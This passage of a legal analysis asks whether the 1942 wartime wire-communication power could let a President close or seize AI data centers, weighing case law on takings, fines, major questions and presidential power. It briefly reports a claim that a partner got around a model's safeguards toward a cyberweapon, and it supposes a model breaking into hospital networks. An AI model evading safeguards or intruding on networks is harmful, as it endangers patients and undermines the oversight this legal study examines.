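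On his last full day in office, Biden revoked most of the 2020 order but kept the delegation (*Executive Order 14146*, 2025). Two months later, Trump told his national security adviser to review all three orders and recommend changes within 180 days, a deadline that fell in September 2025 (*Executive Order 14239*, 2025). The delegation was still in the U.S. Code's notes in March 2026, so the review apparently didn't change it.

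The President must still make the findings the statute requires. In 1942 Roosevelt found in general terms that closures and takeovers were necessary, and he let the board choose the facilities. If a director chose a data center under a similar order, its owner could object that subsection (d) requires the *President* to deem the action necessary, and that he had never considered this building.

The director's office advises on science and has no police or soldiers. The 2020 order leaves out subsection (b), which lets a President use the armed forces to keep people from obstructing communications. If an owner refused to shut down, the director would need help from the Justice Department or another agency.

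There are no ready-made instructions for data centers either. The standing wartime rules in the Code of Federal Regulations set out which circuits common carriers must restore or keep open first. An official shutting down a training cluster would have to write the order from scratch, probably in a hurry.

### Payment for a takeover

Suppose the government takes over a large AI data center for a year and the President certifies $8 billion as just compensation. An owner who accepts that amount is entitled to all of it, while one who objects gets 75%, or $6 billion, and can sue for the rest of what the use was worth.

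| Court's valuation of the year's use | Paid before the lawsuit | Further payment after it |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| $8 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| $11 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion |

In the first case, the owner ends up with less than the President offered. Even an owner who wins has to wait. At 5% simple interest, a four-year delay in receiving $2 billion costs $400 million, although courts usually add interest when the government has taken property. Under Title 47 of the U.S. Code, these claims go to the federal district courts or to what is now the Court of Federal Claims. District courts can hear only claims up to $10,000, so one of this size would go to the Court of Federal Claims.

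The delegation to the science office includes the power to set compensation, so its director could order a takeover and then decide how much to pay the owner. In 1942, the agency using a facility proposed the amount, and Roosevelt kept the final decision for himself.

Deciding whom to pay would be harder than in 1942. One company may own the building, another the processors and a third the model, and a fourth may have rented the machines for the year. Subsection (d) provides for compensation to "the owners", while subsection (e) refers to "the person entitled thereto". A tenant with a lease has a decent claim to a share, but a retailer whose website goes offline probably has none, because the government took none of the retailer's property.

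### Closure without payment

Subsection (d) provides "just compensation" only for use or control, not for closing a facility. The owner of a closed data center would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) suggests that a Fifth Amendment claim would often fail.

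In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to shut down. Copper mines were short of skilled workers, and the board hoped the gold miners would move there. Owners had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop nearly everything except maintenance within 60 days. The board exempted small mines. From November, it also barred owners from selling certain machinery without permission, a rule it relaxed the next August. It lifted the closure on June 30, 1945.

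The Court of Claims ruled that six mine owners deserved compensation because the order was arbitrary. The government estimated that losing these cases could cost it $30 million to $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the order had not taken the owners' property. The government had never occupied or used the mines or taken their equipment. It had only wanted the mines to stop using up machinery and labor.

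The Court contrasted the gold mine case with *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which shows how little it takes to count as possession. The government had taken control of the country's coal mines in 1943 to head off a strike. Pewee's managers kept running the mine as the government's agents, with an American flag flying over it. The Court held that this was a taking and the government had to pay for losses its control had caused. Justice Harlan dissented in the gold mine case because he thought an owner's right to payment should not depend on whether officials had raised a flag.

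The two cases give a President an incentive to close a data center rather than take control of it. Putting the site under the Commerce Department's control just to stop one training run would probably entitle the owner to compensation. Closing the whole building might cost the government nothing, even though it would do much more damage to the owner and everyone else who used the site.

A data center owner could try to distinguish its case from that of the gold mines, because processors become outdated while they sit idle and gold in the ground keeps its value. If a company's processors cost $10 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, an idle year costs it $2 billion. The difference is real, but the Court has usually been reluctant to treat temporary restrictions as takings. In 2002 it refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, and told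 courts to weigh the circumstances instead. The owner would have a much stronger claim if officials removed the processors, because the government would have physical possession of them.

### Fines from 1951

A company that willfully ignored an order could be fined more than the $5,000 maximum stated in subsection (h). A general federal sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, sets higher maximums for most federal crimes. Those maximums apply unless the statute that defines the crime specifically opts out, which subsection (h) does not do.

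| Offense | Maximum fine in subsection (h) | Likely maximum under § 3571 |
|---|---|---|
| Willful disobedience by an individual | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Willful disobedience by a company | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| The same by an individual, with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| The same by a company, with that intent | $20,000 | $500,000 |

The figures in the last column depend on the maximum prison term for each offense. The basic offense is a serious misdemeanor because its maximum is one year, and the version with hostile intent is a felony because its maximum is 20 years.

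Even $500,000 is a small cost for a company in the middle of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Section 3571 also allows a fine of twice what anyone gained from the crime, or twice what it cost its victims. If finishing a forbidden run earned a company $300 million, the fine could reach $600 million. A jury would have to find the amount, and an unreleased model is hard to value. For the executives who decide whether to obey, a possible year in prison is probably a stronger deterrent than any fine.

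### When the power ends

The wire power expires six months after the state or threat of war ends, but subsection (d) doesn't specify who decides when the war or threat has ended. The 1918 resolution was clearer because its powers ended when the President proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. A threat of war usually ends without a treaty and often without a clear date.

Japan surrendered in September 1945, and President Truman abolished the communications board in February 1947. The wire power could have lasted until January 25, 1948, six months after the end date Congress set for the war (July 25, 1947) and more than two years after the surrender.

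Six months was a reasonable period for handing back a telephone line and settling the accounts, but it is a long time for an AI developer. If a threat of war began in January and passed by the end of June, the President could still keep a data center closed until the end of December. The developer's competitors might release one or two new generations of models in that year.

Congress allowed itself to end the power sooner by a concurrent resolution of both chambers. The House committee noted that such a resolution "need not be sent to the President for his approval" and that the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 had a similar provision. Roosevelt wrote in a private memorandum that he considered the Lend-Lease provision unconstitutional but had signed the law because the country needed it. Robert Jackson, his attorney general in 1941, published the memorandum in 1953.

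The Supreme Court came to much the same view in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A statute let either chamber of Congress overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable foreigner to stay, and the House had used this power against Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that a measure that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and then go to the President to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never goes to the President. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling against a law that let the two chambers jointly block Federal Trade Commission rules.

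A resolution that reopened a data center against the President's wishes would plainly change legal rights. The provision in subsection (d) therefore probably can't be defended on the ground that Congress would be ending a temporary power rather than overruling a particular decision. Congress seems to have drawn the same conclusion about a similar law, the National Emergencies Act. In 1985 it amended that law so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the President can veto, but it did not amend Section 706.

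If the provision is invalid, the owner of a closed data center might argue that the whole wire power is invalid too. The owner would say that Congress granted the power only because it could take it back, and that a court should not leave the President with more power than Congress agreed to give. The House committee's attention to the provision slightly supports this argument.

The case for keeping the rest of subsection (d) is much stronger. Under 47 U.S.C. § 608, if one provision of the Communications Act is invalid, the rest stays in force. The Supreme Court relied on that clause in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), when it struck an exception from the Act's ban on robocalls and kept the ban. Congress had also given the President the radio power in 1934 without a provision for ending it by resolution, so it was apparently willing to grant such powers without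 one.

A court would therefore probably strike only the words about the concurrent resolution. Congress could still end a closure early through ordinary legislation, but a President who wanted to keep the data center closed could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

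## How a court might decide the question

If a judge accepted the President's war proclamation, a data center owner's lawsuit would depend on whether the data center is a "facility or station for wire communication". The judge would have no precedent on that phrase and would have to rely on general rules for reading old statutes and deciding how much power they grant.

### Old words and new machines

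Courts give the words of a statute the meaning they had when Congress enacted them. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), a trucking company wanted to send a driver's wage claims to arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 exempts transportation workers' "contracts of employment", but the company argued that the driver had no such contract because he was an independent contractor. The Supreme Court held that in 1925 the phrase covered any agreement to perform work, so the driver's contract was exempt even though lawyers now use the phrase more narrowly.

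A statute's words keep the meaning they had when it was enacted, but they can apply to new things. *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) concerned a 1937 law that taxes railroad workers' "money remuneration". The Court held that stock options were not money as people understood the word in 1937. It added that an electronic paycheck would be, because it serves as a medium of exchange, even though few people were paid that way in 1937.

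An English court had applied the same idea in 1880. The Post Office had a legal monopoly on telegraphs, and the Edison Telephone Company argued that its telephones were not telegraphs. The court held that they were telegraphs within the meaning of the law, even though Parliament had passed it before anyone patented a telephone.

Under these rules, optical fiber, routers and mail servers fall fairly easily within the wire power, because this equipment does what cables and telegraph offices did in 1942. *New Prime* also makes it hard for an owner to narrow the 1934 definition by citing the categories Congress added in 1996.

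The processors are harder to fit within the statute. A rule that lets a general term cover new ways of communicating doesn't turn a different activity into communication. People in 1942 already had an example of computing done over a communication line. In September 1940, the Bell Laboratories engineer George Stibitz let mathematicians at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire type problems into a teletype machine, and a calculator in New York sent back the answers by wire. Anyone describing the demonstration would have called the teletype and the line communication equipment, but would probably have called the machine in New York a calculator, even though it was built from telephone relays.

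The government could reply that a machine can be both a computer and a communications facility, and that Congress chose a very broad definition of wire communication. That argument has some force for an inference service, which answers requests sent from elsewhere, much as Stibitz's calculator did in its 1940 demonstration. It has less force for a training cluster, which does not answer requests from outside users.

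The owner might also cite *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a stolen airplane as a "vehicle" under a federal theft law. The Court reasoned that the word suggested something that moves on land, and that criminal laws should give fair warning. Disobeying a Section 706 order is also a crime, but a company that has received a written order to close a named building has had more warning than McBoyle had, so this argument is fairly weak.

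### When courts demand clear authorization

A judge who found the government's reading plausible might still reject it under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

The Court set out the doctrine most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to base some pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency chose a system that would shift some electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled against the agency, six to three. It accepted that the dictionary meaning of "system" could cover such a shift, but doubted that Congress would have delegated such an important decision through a vague phrase in a little-used part of the law.

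The major questions doctrine could apply even to the closure of one data center, because the justices have considered the power the executive claims as well as what it has done so far. The closure would be much smaller than the student loan plan the Court rejected in 2023, which would have canceled $430 billion of debt, or the vaccine rule it blocked in 2022, which covered 84 million workers. But if government lawyers argued that subsection (d) covers any building with networked computers, they would be claiming power over most of the economy, and the judge would have good reason to call that a major question. The lawyers would do better to defend the closure on a ground that fits few other buildings.

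### The tariff decision

The most recent case to test the doctrine also involved a President using an emergency law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

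Six justices agreed that IEEPA's text, on its ordinary reading, does not authorize tariffs. A tariff is a tax, the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and limits the tariffs' size or duration. In nearly half a century, presidents had often used IEEPA for other purposes but never for tariffs.

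Only three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine: Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine looks "more tenuous" after the decision. A lower court could still apply the 2022 ruling, which had a majority.

Roberts rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He added that a President could invoke IEEPA just by declaring an emergency, and that Congress could take the power back only with a majority large enough to override a veto. Congress would probably need the same majority to end the wire power, because the provision that let the two chambers end it by themselves is probably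 invalid.

In other ways, subsection (d) gives the President a better case than IEEPA did. The tariff dispute was about what the President could do, and the statute did not mention tariffs. Subsection (d) does mention closing a facility and removing its equipment, so the dispute is about which buildings it covers. One reason Roberts gave for distinguishing an older case, in which the Court had allowed President Ford's fees on imported oil, was that the statute there let the President take such action "as he deems necessary". Subsection (d) has nearly the same words, but they give the government only limited help because they let the President judge whether a closure is needed, not whether a building is a communication facility.

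The decision is less helpful to a President who wants to do something milder than close a data center. Government lawyers had argued that a law allowing a total ban on imports must also allow a tariff, which is less drastic. Roberts answered that a tariff is different in kind from the powers Congress had listed. The owner of a data center could make the same argument against an order that keeps it open but forbids one training run.

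### National security and the divided Court

The justices disagreed most about whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs and national security. Justice Kavanaugh had already argued that it does not in his concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld the fund that subsidizes telephone and Internet service. In his view, Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility to protect America" in those areas.

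He repeated this in the tariff case, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined. His main example was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention, and the Court let the government detain an American citizen accused of fighting alongside the Taliban. Kavanaugh also wrote that six of the nine justices apparently would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, because the three dissenters would not and Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not recognize it at all. Still, he called the matter "at least an open question".

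Roberts did not rule out this view. He accepted that Congress may want to give a President flexibility in security matters, but saw no reason to presume that intent for tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone in peacetime.

Gorsuch drew the line differently, reasoning that the doctrine may have less force when a statute overlaps with a power the President already has under the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces. He noted that IEEPA "is not a wartime statute". Subsection (d) is a wartime statute, so a President could argue that it supports his role as commander in chief. That argument would be good for a closure that stops a foreign army from using American computers, but poor for closing an Ohio data center because of what a company's model might do, since commanding the military doesn't normally include supervising private research.

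Justice Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as a way of reading a statute in context. Her example is a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. An overnight trip to an amusement park would be fun, but most people would not think the parent had approved it. Barrett does not require an explicit statement from Congress, and less obvious clues can persuade her. The wartime setting of subsection (d) favors the government, but its references to FCC rules and stations suggest that Congress was thinking about communications.

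Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, relied only on ordinary statutory interpretation. She counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the relevant part of IEEPA and found that reading in a power to tax would make one of them unlike the other 98. Reading subsection (d) the same way might help an owner, because everything else in it concerns communications. But Kagan has read broad statutes generously before, including in her *West Virginia* dissent. Jackson added that she would consult committee reports, which in this case contain much more about lines than about the businesses connected to them.

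Thomas wrote separately that Congress may hand over most of its powers, but not the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. He regarded importing as a privilege. Running a data center on one's own land is much closer to a property right, so his theory would help a President less here than it did with tariffs.

When Kavanaugh does apply the doctrine, he looks at four factors. They divide fairly evenly for an AI data center.

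| Factor | For the government | For the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the power is new | Roosevelt put the wire power to use in 1942 | No President appears to have used it against a computer |
| How officials have read the statute | In 2010 they cited Section 706 as a power for cyber emergencies | They have published no reading that covers processors |
| Whether the action suits the official | National defense is the President's job | The Act concerns communications, and AI training is a different field |
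| Whether the wording is clear | "Any facility" and "closing" are plain words | Coverage of computing depends on the word "incidental" in a definition |

Kavanaugh also observed that the doctrine matters only when the government would otherwise win. It would therefore add little for a training cluster, whose owner already has the better reading of the statute. It would also matter less for a building full of mail servers, which the statute covers fairly clearly. The doctrine could change the result for an inference service, where the ordinary arguments are close.

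### Deference and presidential power without a statute

The government could not expect much deference. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, though judges may still give weight to an interpretation that officials adopted soon after a statute's passage and have held consistently. That case concerned federal agencies, not the President, but it would be odd for a court to defer more to a President's new reading of a 92-year-old definition than to the FCC's.

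Roosevelt's order of March 1942 comes closest to the kind of early interpretation that deserves weight. It supports reading Section 706 to allow closing parts of a facility, but it doesn't help decide whether the section covers computers. The White House notes that called Section 706 "very broad" were written more than 60 years after Congress enacted the wire power, and officials kept them from the public.

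If subsection (d) did not cover the building, the President might claim power directly from the Constitution, as Charles Fahy suggested for cables in 1941. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a serious obstacle to that claim. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Department to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying that the army needed the steel. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that neither a statute nor the President's role as commander in chief authorized the seizure.

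Courts now rely mostly on Jackson's concurrence. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The meaning of "facility for wire communication" therefore also affects how much authority the President has. He would have the most if the term covers the data center, and less if he closed a private building that Congress left out of the law. Jackson also worried that a President could gain control over industry at home by sending troops abroad. Using the war with Iran to close an unrelated data center would come close to that.

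An owner could also cite Justice Felix Frankfurter's concurrence in *Youngstown*, in which he counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 when Congress had specifically allowed the seizure of production, transportation, communications or storage facilities. Congress evidently treated these as separate subjects. In June 1943, less than a year and a half after it created the wire power, it let the President seize any "plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of war materials. The President would have needed that law much less if the wire power had already covered any building that depended on its wires.

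But a case under the 1943 law suggests that owners can't count on a narrow reading. In December 1944, Roosevelt had the Army take over stores and warehouses belonging to Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company that was defying wartime labor orders. A trial judge ruled that selling goods was not "production," but a divided appeals court read the word broadly enough to include the company's business. The Supreme Court later had the case dismissed as moot because the Army had returned the property. Two judges had stretched a word about factories to cover a retailer while the country was at war, and a modern court might stretch a word about telegraphs to cover data centers and cloud services.

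### The speech objection

An inference service carries users' questions and a model's answers, so its owner could argue that closing it violates the First Amendment. This objection has only moderate support in case law. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, since the law was not aimed at the books. In January 2025, the Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although some 170 million Americans used the service. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted the government's concern about China collecting users' data.

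A President who closed a data center because its model was breaking into hospital networks would have a similar defense. The owner would have a much stronger claim if the evidence showed that the President disliked the model's political answers or wanted to punish the company for criticizing him. The owner of a closed training cluster would have the weakest speech claim because the cluster has no users. A judge worried about speech could also avoid the constitutional question by reading "facility" narrowly, perhaps to cover only the equipment the government had shown to be dangerous.

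### What the June 2026 order proves

The Commerce Department did not use Section 706 for its June 12, 2026 order to Anthropic, the government's most direct action against an AI model so far. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban on foreign nationals' use of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic kept its other models running but warned that the same standard, applied to its competitors, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

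The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other companies' models could also find.

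The government did not publish the order, but its later letter makes it fairly clear that the legal basis was export control law. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that law's terms when he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day, DW reported. The dispute lasted 18 days and apparently ended without a court ruling.

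An owner might argue that officials would have used Section 706 if they had thought it covered AI. Courts sometimes treat the long disuse of a power as evidence that it does not exist. But this episode is very weak evidence, because officials had a more convenient tool in export control law and so had no reason to try a doubtful one. Export control law needs no proclamation of war, and the department can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect. It also suited the problem better, because officials wanted to keep foreigners from using two finished models and apparently did not want to close a building.

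Export law wasn't a perfect fit either. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using a model over the Internet counts as an "export". In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Commerce acted five months later, apparently under existing law. The executive branch was therefore willing to rely on a contested reading of a statute while Congress was still considering a clearer one, and it might do the same with Section 706.

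### What the 2026 bills prove

The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill that would make companies maintain the ability to stop inference, could support a similar argument that the President lacks the power, since Congress would not otherwise need new legislation, but legislators also propose bills to remove a doubt or put conditions on a power they think already exists. The sponsors of the 2010 cybersecurity bill, for example, argued for new legislation because they thought Section 706 gave the President too much power.

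A bill that has not passed is also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1942. The Supreme Court has given some weight to Congress's refusal to act, as in *West Virginia*, but there Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected programs much like the agency's. The 2026 bill mainly concerns what companies must be able to do themselves, not the closing of a facility in wartime.

Expert calls for new laws deserve the same caution. Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a full system for licensing advanced AI would almost certainly need legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Both meant permanent rules for an industry. A President without the authority to create such rules could still be able to close one building during a war.

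### Two short opinions

Suppose the President has validly proclaimed a threat of war and closed a building in Ohio where a company runs an AI model for remote users and trains the next one. A judge who ruled for the government might write:

> Congress let the President close "any facility or station for wire communication". Millions of people send questions to this building by wire, and it exists in large part to send answers back. The Act counts the receipt and delivery of messages as part of wire communication, and it has no exception for a facility that also computes. The drafters did not know of AI models, but they chose general words, which cover later inventions that fit them. The company says that so great a power needs a clearer statement, but Congress expressly allowed the President to close facilities and remove their equipment, and it did so for wartime, when the need for speed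 is greatest. This ruling does not extend to a factory that orders parts online or an office with a networked printer, because those places do not exist to exchange messages with the public. The court need not decide whether the President could close a training cluster with no outside users. This company trains and serves its models on the same machines and has offered no way to close one operation without the other, so the order stands.

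A judge who ruled for the owner might write:

A court might uphold an order closing a data center only for the building's outside lines and the equipment that serves them, and hold the rest void. Section 706 lets the President close a facility for wire communication, and the court could find that a data center is a facility for computing. The company uses wires to reach its customers, as banks and hospitals do, and the President may close those wires and the equipment that connects them to the building. But the processors compose an answer before its transmission begins, and they train new models without sending anything to anyone outside. The Act covers equipment that is incidental to transmission, which would not include these processors, because the transmission is incidental to their computing. The government might say it would close only buildings that communicate a great deal, but Congress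 wrote no such test, and without one the President could close almost any modern workplace. When Congress wanted him to have power over factories and mines during World War II, it passed a law that named them. Even if the danger is as grave as the President believes, he can cut the building's outside lines immediately and ask Congress for authority over the rest.
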